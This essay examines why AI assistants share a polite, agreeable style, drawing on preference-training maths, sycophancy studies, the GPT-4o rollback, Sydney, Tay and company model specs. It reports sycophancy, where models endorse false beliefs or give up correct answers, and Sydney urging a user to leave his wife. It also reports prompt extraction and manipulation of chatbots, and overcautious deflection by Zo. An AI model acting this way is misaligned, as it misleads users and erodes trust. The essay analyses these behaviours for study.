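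Amazon introduced Alexa in the same year. Heather Zorn, who ran a team responsible for its personality, said that Amazon had wanted it to be helpful, humble and smart, qualities the company also valued in itself. Google Assistant followed in 2016. Google gave it no human name but wrote a detailed life story for its voice. James Giangola, who worked on the persona, told *The Atlantic* in 2018 that the character came from Colorado, was the youngest daughter of a research librarian and a physics professor, had won a children's edition of *Jeopardy!* and liked kayaking. Users never heard this story, which was meant to help writers and voice actors stay consistent. In its guidance for outside developers, Google argued that people infer a character from any voice, so a designer who does not choose one leaves it to chance.

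By 2016 four rival companies had each produced a helpful, modest assistant with some prepared humour without using preference training, so such training cannot be the only reason that assistants resemble one another. But these cases are not independent, because the writers were watching what users enjoyed and what caused embarrassment, and the companies could copy each other.

### Insults and the UNESCO report

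The assistants' modest manner looked worse when users were abusive. In 2017 *Quartz* journalist Leah Fessler tested how four assistants replied to sexual insults and propositions. Siri answered one insult with "I'd blush if I could", and Alexa thanked Fessler for the feedback.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, used Siri's line as the title of a 2019 report on women's digital skills, *I'd Blush if I Could*. An essay in the report noted that most leading assistants had a female voice by default. It argued that when assistants with female voices obey blunt commands and respond to hostility with deference, people learn to see women as obliging and tolerant of poor treatment. It recommended that companies stop making the default voice female, explore a neutral machine voice, and program assistants to discourage insults.

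The essay documented the assistants' replies well. It also argued, plausibly, that using an assistant changes how people treat women, but it offered little direct evidence for this, and confirming it would require a different kind of study.

Later accounts sometimes credit the report with changes that came before it. By early 2018 Amazon had given Alexa a "disengage mode", which answered explicit remarks with lines such as "I'm not going to respond to that." Apple had replaced Siri's blushing reply by April 2019, a month before UNESCO published the report. The default voices changed more slowly. Google labelled its voices by colour and began assigning them to new users at random. In 2021 Apple started asking English-speaking users to choose a voice during setup, and Amazon added a masculine voice for Alexa. Apple described its change as part of a long-standing commitment to diversity and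 did not mention UNESCO. The report probably added to the pressure, but nobody has shown that it caused any particular change.

### Tay and Sydney

In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. Its persona was meant to be unruly, within limits. It used teenage slang and had the phrase "zero chill" in its profile. Microsoft already ran a popular chatbot in China called XiaoIce and wanted to see how a similar one would work in a different culture.

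Within a day, users had got Tay to post racist, sexist and Holocaust-denying messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Peter Lee, then a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and wrote that a group of users had exploited a specific vulnerability in a coordinated attack. Reporters found that many of the worst posts came from a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to, although people usually say that Tay learned to be racist from the internet overnight. Other offensive posts were Tay's own replies, but Microsoft never published enough for outsiders to tell how far those came from learning.

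Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, appeared that December and was far more cautious. It changed the subject when users brought up politics or religion, and it drew complaints for doing so even when their remarks were harmless.

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Within days, a student named Kevin Liu got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, which Microsoft confirmed was genuine. In the prompt, Microsoft gave the chatbot the internal name Sydney, told it to keep that name secret, and asked for replies that were positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging.

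In some long conversations the model behaved differently. It insisted to one user that the year was still 2022 and told him that he had not been a good user. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. During their two-hour conversation, Roose had asked it to describe its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide. He provoked some of this, but he had not asked for a declaration of love, and the model continued after he tried to change the subject.

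On 15 February Microsoft explained that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes reflected the tone of the person writing to it, which led to "a style we didn't intend". The company's first remedy, on 17 February, was to limit conversations to five exchanges rather than redesign the chatbot's personality. Users found that the chatbot now ended the chat when they asked about its feelings. Within days Microsoft began to relax the limits, and in early March it let users choose between creative, balanced and precise styles.

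Some users complained that Microsoft had "lobotomized" Bing and campaigned for Sydney's return. Others objected in a similar way two and a half years later, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

Microsoft said that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature it had started testing in India in 2020, a less dramatic account than the legend that soon spread, in which a true self had broken through the company's restraints. The famous transcripts come from long or provocative sessions that users chose to publish, so they cannot establish how often ordinary users saw such behaviour. But they show that a written instruction to be positive was not enough to keep the persona stable over a long conversation, and that Microsoft had either not found this problem before releasing the product or not fixed it.

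### Alexa+ and Siri AI in 2026

Amazon and Apple have since rebuilt their voice assistants around large language models, with different approaches to personality. Amazon treats it as a setting, so users can choose between a gentle helper and a cheeky one, as Bob's customers could. Its new assistant, Alexa+, is free for all Prime members (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Users can change its voice and personality by speaking to it or in the app (Godwin, 2026, *How to change Amazon Alexa's voice and personality*). Begeek's *Amazon donne enfin un nouveau ton à Alexa* (2026) lists brief, relaxed, warm and more provocative styles, with up to eight voices depending on the country. The choice doesn't affect the accuracy of Alexa's answers or what it can do.

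Apple has taken the opposite approach with Siri AI, which it announced in June 2026 and released in September. *Apple's upgraded Siri is built for business, won't be your AI girlfriend* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes an interview in which Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, contrasted Siri with chatbots that use "sycophancy" to hold people's attention and draw out personal details. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, told a French television programme that "Siri AI is not designed to be your friend" and that it would resist attempts to form a relationship, according to *Apple CEO John Ternus Says Siri AI Is 'Not Designed to Be Your Friend'* (Blake, 2026).

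One line of Siri's instructions takes the same approach, telling the model that it is software, with no emotions, body, gender, nationality or personal history. Google did nearly the opposite when it invented a kayaker from Colorado. Saleem (2026), in *Apple Reminds Siri AI That It's A Software*, quotes the line from a post by Max Weinbach, a tester. Saleem guesses that Apple wants to avoid controversies over bias, but the line also suits a product whose makers do not want people to treat it as a companion.

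The new Siri is curter with some users than the old one. When a beta tester tried to get it to discuss a sexually explicit image, it replied, "I am ending this conversation," and locked him out of the thread, according to Bonggolto. This single lockout shows that Apple is willing to let Siri refuse a request curtly, but not whether Siri flatters people less than its rivals do when they ask for an opinion of their business plan, which is the harder part of Federighi's promise. Apple has kept one setting that affects tone, which lets users on some iPhones adjust the speed and "expressiveness" of Siri's voice (Brome, 2026, *iOS 27 Intros Siri AI*).

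## The view that training on approval produces the style

The simplest explanation for the shared manner is that people reward it. If raters in preference training tend to like courteous, tidy and agreeable replies, every company that trains this way will push its model toward such replies, even if nobody there intended to.

However, the assistants' habits are strong even though raters' preferences are often slight. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, three companies' models took the same reassuring stance in more than nine replies out of ten. If training on approval produces the style, it must turn weak preferences into strong habits, and the mathematics of preference training gives a reason why it would.

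### From ratings to a score

Suppose a rater chooses between two replies, A and B, to which the reward model gives the scores r_A and r_B. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

How often raters pick each reply depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, raters pick each reply half the time, and if A scores 1 point higher, they pick A about 73% of the time. The gap can also be calculated from the raters' choices, since it equals the natural logarithm of the odds that they choose A.

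If the company trained the assistant on these scores alone, the model could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so the company subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number, β, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The best possible result of this training has an exact form:

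π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here r(y) is the score of reply y, π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model gives that reply, and π\*(y) is the probability after training. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and the formula uses it because the probabilities must be scaled to add up to 1. Before that scaling, training multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score, and a smaller β makes that growth steeper.

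### How a slight taste becomes a habit

Suppose two replies are equally correct, raters pick the more agreeable one 55% of the time, and the starting model gives each reply half the time. The score gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4, so the trained model gives that reply about 88% of the time.

The result depends heavily on β and on how often the starting model gave the agreeable reply:

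| β | Agreeable replies after training, from 50% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.04 | 99% | 94% |

Researchers have trained with β values this low. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used 0.1 in one set of experiments in *From Lists to Emojis*, and Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used 0.04 in *A Long Way to Go*. But the same β can have different effects in different projects because developers scale their rewards differently.

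The example also assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the reward model has learned them exactly. It further assumes that the two replies differ only in agreeableness, that no other reward discourages agreeableness, and that training reaches the optimum, which real training only approximates. The calculation shows how large an effect a small preference could have under these conditions, but it doesn't predict how any particular assistant will behave.

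*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure described above, makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. Training increases agreement if agreeing replies are overrepresented among those with high scores. It is not enough for raters to prefer agreement in most comparisons. For example, suppose raters pick the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet agreeing replies score slightly lower on average, so light training would make the model agree a little less.

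Shapira and colleagues also measured how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. When they had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Training with these reward models would thus lead an assistant to correct the user on most questions but give in on a large minority.

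### What raters have favoured

The best-known evidence that raters like agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave more positive feedback on writing when the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

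To see whether ratings could have caused this, they examined 15,000 pairs of replies from data Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model used those features to predict which reply the rater chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so the five-point advantage in the example above is realistic for this data.

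Sharma and colleagues then tested how often a persuasive falsehood would be preferred to a correction. They collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each, chose the most persuasive of 4,096 replies that agreed with it. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately severe, since few ordinary replies are this persuasive. The results suggest that raters sometimes reward agreement because they cannot tell that it is wrong, and that adding more raters of the same kind would not fix this.

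Besides tending to agree with users, the assistants are thorough and orderly, and researchers found that replies with these traits also got higher ratings. Singhal and colleagues trained models on three sets of preferences and found that replies became longer each time. On one set of general questions, the average reply grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared replies of similar length, only 2% of the gain in score remained for the general questions, compared with 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

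They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored replies only on how close they came to a target length. On the general questions, simulated raters preferred the resulting model to the starting one 56% of the time, almost as often as they preferred a model with standard training (58%). Rewarding length alone can therefore reproduce much of what then counted as improvement. The simulated raters were language models and may have favoured long replies, so the result doesn't show that people would be equally satisfied.

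Zhang, Xiong and colleagues studied formatting using nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors chat with two models and vote for one. The winning replies averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. People also favoured bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and GPT-4 showed the same preferences, usually more strongly. When the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs of replies that were identical except that one had an affirmative phrase or bold type, it chose that one almost 90% of the time.

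A small amount of this data is enough to pass the habit on. When the researchers removed every example with a list from a set of training data, the resulting reward model favoured the reply with a list in 51% of otherwise identical pairs. That figure rose to 77.5% after they added pairs in which the reply with a list won, equal to just 0.7% of the data.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns of "prefix bias", in which the beginning of a reply disproportionately influences which reply the rater picks. This could help explain why so many replies begin by praising the question or reassuring the user, though nobody has tested that link directly. The book also describes excess length and formatting as easier to detect and correct than sycophancy, which reflects human weaknesses that a company may not think to mention in its instructions to raters.

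Some of these preferences are reasonable, since a longer reply may contain more information and a list can be easier to follow than a paragraph. But a model can add a list or an exclamation mark to any reply, whether or not it helps, and learning to do this is easier than learning to give better advice.

### Why replies become less varied

Training on approval might also explain why assistants compare time to a river and pick the oak when asked to name a tree. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a "typicality bias", a preference for familiar, predictable text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to think more highly of text that is easy to process.

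The researchers write a reply's score as its real usefulness plus a bonus for being typical:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y) + noise

The base model's probability for a reply, π_ref(y), measures how typical the reply is, and α is the strength of the bias toward typical replies. The estimates of α come from 6,874 pairs of replies in a public dataset, where raters had judged the two replies in each pair equally correct. The more typical reply still tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where 0 would mean no bias.

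Putting this score into the formula for the best possible result gives:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

When several replies are equally good, as with jokes or metaphors, only the first part distinguishes them. If α equals β, for instance, the exponent is 2, and a joke that the base model told three times as often as another becomes nine times as likely as the other. The measured values of α cannot go directly into this formula, because the researchers estimated them from the average probability per token rather than the probability of whole replies, but the direction of the effect is clear. In the paper's illustration, five requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same pun about getting "mugged".

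The argument is about one model repeating itself, but it could also apply across different companies' models. If their base models learned from similar text, their most typical replies will be similar too, and training will push each model towards them. However, raters may prefer a typical reply over an equally correct one because it is clearer, in which case part of α measures good writing.

Some of the variety remains. When the researchers asked models for five replies with the probability of each, creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with an ordinary request, and the models recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

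In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that much of the narrowing happens before preference training begins. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a copy from every stage of training. They collected 16 replies to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. In the version trained to reason step by step, fine-tuning on example replies removed 62% of the base model's variety and preference training removed another 4%. In the version trained to answer directly, the figures were 38% and 23%.

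Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training examples. The reasoning version learned from examples produced by only two other models, while the direct version also learned from a broader mixture. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning on examples can leave a model less varied or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data. Preference training probably contributes to the sameness of the assistants' ideas, but imitating a narrow set of examples can contribute as much or more.

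Making replies better may also make them less varied. In the Olmo tests, a judge model rated stories from both trained versions above the base model's more than 97% of the time. But 16 stories from the trained versions amounted to about 2.6 distinct ones, compared with about 6.9 for the same number from the base model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public case of approval changing an assistant's tone is an update that OpenAI withdrew within days. The company released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

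OpenAI trained its models with reward signals for whether a reply was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's written standard for model behaviour, and whether users liked it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This data was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but the company found that user feedback can also favour more agreeable replies.

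Unlike hired workers, users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating replies to their own requests. Someone who tells ChatGPT something mistaken and gets agreement has reason to press thumbs-up both because the reply is pleasant and because it seems correct. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training on users' ratings makes models more sycophantic than training on independent workers' ratings, but they have not tested this.

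OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests generally looked good, and people seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users who get it with those of users who don't. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

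The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers despite the unease of a few testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday it saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to train the model explicitly away from sycophancy and to let users choose among several default personalities. The longer account added changes to how it approves new models:

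- Problems with personality, deception or reliability could now block a release, even when A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the review before release.
- Testers' judgments would carry more weight, and some users could opt in to try models early.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

This episode supports the approval view because it connects a particular signal to a change in tone that OpenAI had not intended. But the update also included changes to memory and newer training data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have contributed to the problem. The company did not publish tests that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

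OpenAI also said that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The formula shows how this could make a model much more agreeable even if users' tastes stay the same. In an invented example, users' approval adds 0.2 to the score of an agreeable reply and the main signal subtracts 0.3. The net gap is −0.1, and with β = 0.1, training turns an even split into 27% agreeable replies. If the company halves the weight of the main signal, the net gap becomes +0.05 and the share rises to 62%.

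### Tracing habits to particular data

OpenAI explained its own update afterwards. Research from 2026 has begun to predict a model's habits from the preference data before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied Dolci, an open dataset that gives each prompt a preferred and a rejected reply. They used a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts, and recorded which features were more common in the preferred replies. They then trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on the data to see what changed.

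Differences between preferred and rejected replies predicted how much each group of features would change during training, accounting for about 90% of the variation. Formatting and an assistant-like tone stood out across the dataset. Other habits appeared only with certain kinds of prompt, and the predictions for these were less accurate. For example, when users presented speculative ideas about physics, the trained model more often adopted their framing without correcting it.

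Bhalla and colleagues also showed that changing the data or the reward changes the style. Preference training had made the model use more bold type, emojis, tables and em dashes. When the researchers left those tokens out of training or penalised the formatting, its use mostly returned to earlier levels, generally with little loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment, they altered the training data for 5% of prompts to favour cheerful replies, and the model became more cheerful. They did the same with formality and conflict avoidance.

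This is strong evidence that preference data shapes style, but weaker evidence that human approval does. Olmo 3's developers also used Dolci, and Karouzos and colleagues report that a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs for the version that answers directly. A model trained on such data may learn to match another model's judgments rather than learning directly from people's.

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward it had designed. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI had trained the model for a personality preset called "Nerdy", using a reward meant to encourage playful language. The reward tended to score replies higher if they mentioned one of these creatures. The preset accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but two-thirds of its mentions of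 "goblin".

The habit then spread to replies outside the preset, although OpenAI had applied the reward only within it. The company suspects a feedback loop in which replies with goblins scored well, some of them became examples for later fine-tuning, and the next model used the word more often. OpenAI retired the preset in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training and still had the habit, so the company added an instruction against it in its coding product.

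Users had not asked for goblins, and some had complained that the model was overfamiliar. In the approval view, training enlarges a small advantage in score. This mechanism therefore works for any reward, including one a company's staff wrote. A shared style could come from similar ratings or just as easily from companies designing similar rewards.

### Where approval is not enough

Other rewards can suppress a style as well as produce one. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example with two replies, this deduction equals the gap between their scores, so subtracting 0.20 from the agreeable reply's score restores the even split. Unwarranted agreement is hard to recognize, though, because a reply can endorse a false belief through its tone or what it leaves out.

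Developers were already counteracting the effects of approval to some degree. Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model partly on an AI's judgments, and Sharma and colleagues found that using this reward model had mixed effects. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies gave in less often to a user's wrong answer. During Claude 2's training, however, the model's feedback became more biased towards what the user liked. A version of the reward model prompted to favour truthful replies consistently selected less sycophantic ones.

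OpenAI also promised to train later models away from flattery. In trait rankings by Krishna and colleagues, GPT-5.1 avoided the trait "sycophantic", which fits with that promise but does not show how much the model flatters people in ordinary use. Companies can outweigh approval in training when they try, so a style that remains in their products is partly one they have accepted.

Another objection is that parts of the style appear before preference training. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training to find where sycophancy originates. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, sometimes suggesting a wrong answer beforehand and sometimes objecting after a correct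 answer.

Every base model already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted more if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But base models mostly kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. Every post-trained version abandoned its answer after such objections more often than its base model did, even when it had been equally sure. The models were small, and multiple-choice questions are far from ordinary conversation, but the distinction between suggested answers and bare objections helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about where sycophancy comes from.

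The second result supports the approval view less clearly than it first appears to, because some of the versions that gave in had learned only from example replies and had not yet had any preference training. Approval may still have influenced them indirectly, since developers often take such examples from existing assistants, which other companies had already trained on ratings. Yao and colleagues did not test this possibility. Testing it would require two otherwise identical models, one fine-tuned on replies by people and the other on replies by an assistant.

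## The view that companies choose a broadly acceptable voice

On this view, each company deliberately chooses how its assistant sounds. It wants an assistant that hardly anyone will object to, so it writes guidance describing one and trains its model to follow that guidance. Users' approval is one of the things the company considers when making this choice.

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detailed ones.

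### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it many times. Each instruction in it has one of five levels of authority, which from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Developers and users cannot override a root rule, but a hint is enough to override a guideline. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. That request implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

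OpenAI treats tone and style as guidelines. It could have left these guidelines out and let the model work out a suitable manner from general principles, but it thought this would be impractical during a conversation and would make the model less predictable. The default style is therefore a deliberate guess about what an unfamiliar user wants.

Until October 2026, OpenAI's guess at a broadly acceptable voice was quite detailed. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summed up the default style of the February 2025 version as warm, empathetic and helpful. Later versions had sections called "Be warm" and "Be clear and direct", and OpenAI tried to settle conflicts between such rules. For instance, the model should be polite but not tell white lies that could amount to sycophancy. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply mentions the heavy regulation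 and starts on the plan, while the rejected one opens with ethical questions. OpenAI also uses these examples to show the tone it wants, which it finds hard to describe in prose.

OpenAI rebuilt its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values as the new basis: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most of the detailed style rules are gone. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the changelog explains the change by saying style should depend more on users' preferences. The spec still covers courtesy, since Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes "care" as including relevant social and professional norms. It also still bans flattery. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites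 its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice, but objects that OpenAI treated part of the persona as if it were tone. OpenAI removed kindness, "love humanity" and "be curious" along with the style rules. "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire," he writes, and he would have given all three more authority instead.

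The cuts also offer a way to test the policy view. If the written rules produced the voice, models trained without them should gradually lose it, or at least vary more from one user to the next. It is too early to know whether this is happening. Training can lag behind changes to the Spec, and OpenAI may have unpublished style guidance.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published the current version of its counterpart, the constitution for Claude, in January 2026. Anthropic mostly describes a character and explains why it wants Claude to have it, whereas OpenAI mostly writes rules for behavior. Mowshowitz thinks the October revision widened this difference.

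Anthropic hopes Claude will have traits such as curiosity, calm, warmth, directness, openness and courage. Claude may change its tone to suit the setting, but its values and personality should stay the same. Anthropic also sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people do. Claude should be tactful without being dishonest, so it should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present.

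The constitution's passage on politics comes closest to stating the policy view outright. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people across deep moral and political divides and is therefore expected to be fair and reticent. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral words and keep its opinions on heated issues to itself. But Anthropic does not want Claude to be too bland, and it also lists needless caveats, unrequested lectures and unfounded suspicion of the user as failures.

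In *Claude's Character*, its 2024 account of how it shaped Claude 3, Anthropic rejected three ways for a model to deal with people who disagree with one another. It argued that a model that adopts each user's views is pandering, that one with middle-of-the-road views still presses a single set of views on everybody, and that one that claims to have no opinions is misleading, because training leaves a model with leanings. Anthropic preferred a model that was open about its leanings and curious about other people's views. By 2026, the company had moved towards a more broadly acceptable manner, allowing Claude to decline to share an opinion as long as it admitted to having one.

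### What the other companies ask for

Google publishes much less. In its short statement of principles for the Gemini app, Google says replies should not judge the user's point of view, and should give a range of views when a user asks for an opinion without offering their own. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. In April 2025, Meta released a suggested system prompt with its Llama 4 models for developers to use in their own products. The prompt is brief but unusually focused on manner.

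| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta (Llama 4 prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Do not tell people what they seem to want to hear | No flattery and no white lies | No instruction |
| Moralising | Start on a lawful request without an ethical preamble | No unrequested lectures or needless caveats | Never lecture people to be nicer |
| Politics | Objective, unless the user asks for a side | Balanced, usually without an opinion | Write opinionated text on request |
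| Warmth | Suited to the context; most style rules cut in October 2026 | One of Claude's character traits | "Companionable and confident" |
| Adapting to the user | Follow explicit requests and hints | Change the tone but keep the personality | Notice when someone only wants to chat or vent |

These instructions overlap enough to explain much of the assistants' similarity. All three companies want a friendly assistant that does the task without preaching. Their instructions may overlap because the companies have similar customers or read one another's documents. OpenAI has put the Model Spec in the public domain, so any rival may copy it word for word.

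One difficulty is that the style is older than the documents. ChatGPT was already courteous and orderly when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, some 18 months before the first Model Spec. But well before then, OpenAI was giving style instructions to the contractors who rated replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the paper on ChatGPT's predecessor, InstructGPT, reproduces some of them. OpenAI asked for clear language and no rambling. In borderline cases, contractors were to choose the reply they would rather get from a "customer assistant who is trying to help you with this task".

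That instruction makes it hard to separate this view from the approval view. The contractors were recording their preferences, but OpenAI had told them to judge the replies as customer service. A model trained on those ratings learned what the contractors liked in a role the company had chosen.

### How a written trait becomes a habit

A document changes nothing until a company trains a model on it. The most direct way of doing so is character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version in *Open Character Training*, which works roughly like this:

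1. The researchers write a short list of statements in the first person, describing a character.
2. A larger model, the teacher, gets the list in its system prompt and answers a set of requests in character. The model to be trained answers the same requests in its usual manner.
3. Each pair of answers becomes a comparison that the teacher's answer wins, and the smaller model learns from these comparisons.
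4. The smaller model then writes reflections on its own character and holds conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tune it on these texts.

The third step uses direct preference optimization, a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the best possible result of training on approval, rearranged to give the score:

r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + constant

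As before, π_ref(y) is the probability of a reply before training, and π(y) is its probability now. A reply that has become more likely in effect has a high score. The method adjusts the probabilities directly until these implied scores predict which reply in each pair was preferred.

Character training uses the same mathematics as training on people's ratings, but its comparisons are much more one-sided. When raters only slightly prefer the agreeable reply, its odds should ideally rise by only a limited amount. In character training, the reply that fits the description wins every comparison, so the formula sets no limit, and the developer decides how strong the trait becomes by choosing when to end training. A company can therefore make a trait stronger than a slight preference among raters would.

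Maiya and colleagues gave three small open models 11 characters, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. The models' scores on standard tests of ability barely changed. Krishna and colleagues later used a trait-choice test much like Maiya and colleagues' to compare nine developers' models.

So a courteous manner is not technically necessary. If academic researchers can make an assistant sarcastic without making it less capable, Google can too, and no major company ships a sarcastic assistant as its default, which looks like a decision. The evidence is limited, though, because the largest of the three models had eight billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant, and the experiments did not measure whether people would enjoy using the sarcastic one for a month.

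### Why a company would choose caution

The most obvious reason is the size of the audience. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in total. A default voice that annoys 1% of them would annoy 12 million people a week.

Most users are also strangers to the company. The rule that Horvitz's group at Microsoft used for interruptions applies equally well to jokes. If offending someone does 19 times as much harm as amusing them does good, the assistant should joke only when it is more than 95% sure that the user will enjoy it. It can rarely be that sure at the start of a conversation, so a plain and friendly manner is safer, even if most people would have enjoyed the joke.

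Business customers are even less tolerant, because an assistant on their website speaks for them. In January 2024 a customer of DPD, a parcel delivery firm, got its chatbot to swear at him and write a poem about how useless the company was. His screenshots spread widely, and DPD switched off that part of the service. Companies that sell models to such firms have a strong reason to choose a default voice that is unlikely to embarrass a customer, and to let customers ask for a livelier one if they want it.

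Press scandals also give companies a reason to choose a broadly acceptable voice, as Microsoft had learned from Tay and Sydney. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal chatbot standards, which allowed bots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, and a US senator opened an investigation.

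The companies say openly that legal and reputational risks influence them. One of the three goals listed at the start of the Model Spec was to protect OpenAI's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh legal, financial and reputational harm to the company, but not to favour Anthropic's interests in other ways. An earlier version, which a user extracted from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, included a "dual newspaper test" in which Claude was to imagine its reply in an article about harmful AI and then in one about preachy and paternalistic AI. A reply that would not embarrass Anthropic in either article is likely to be helpful, polite and rather careful.

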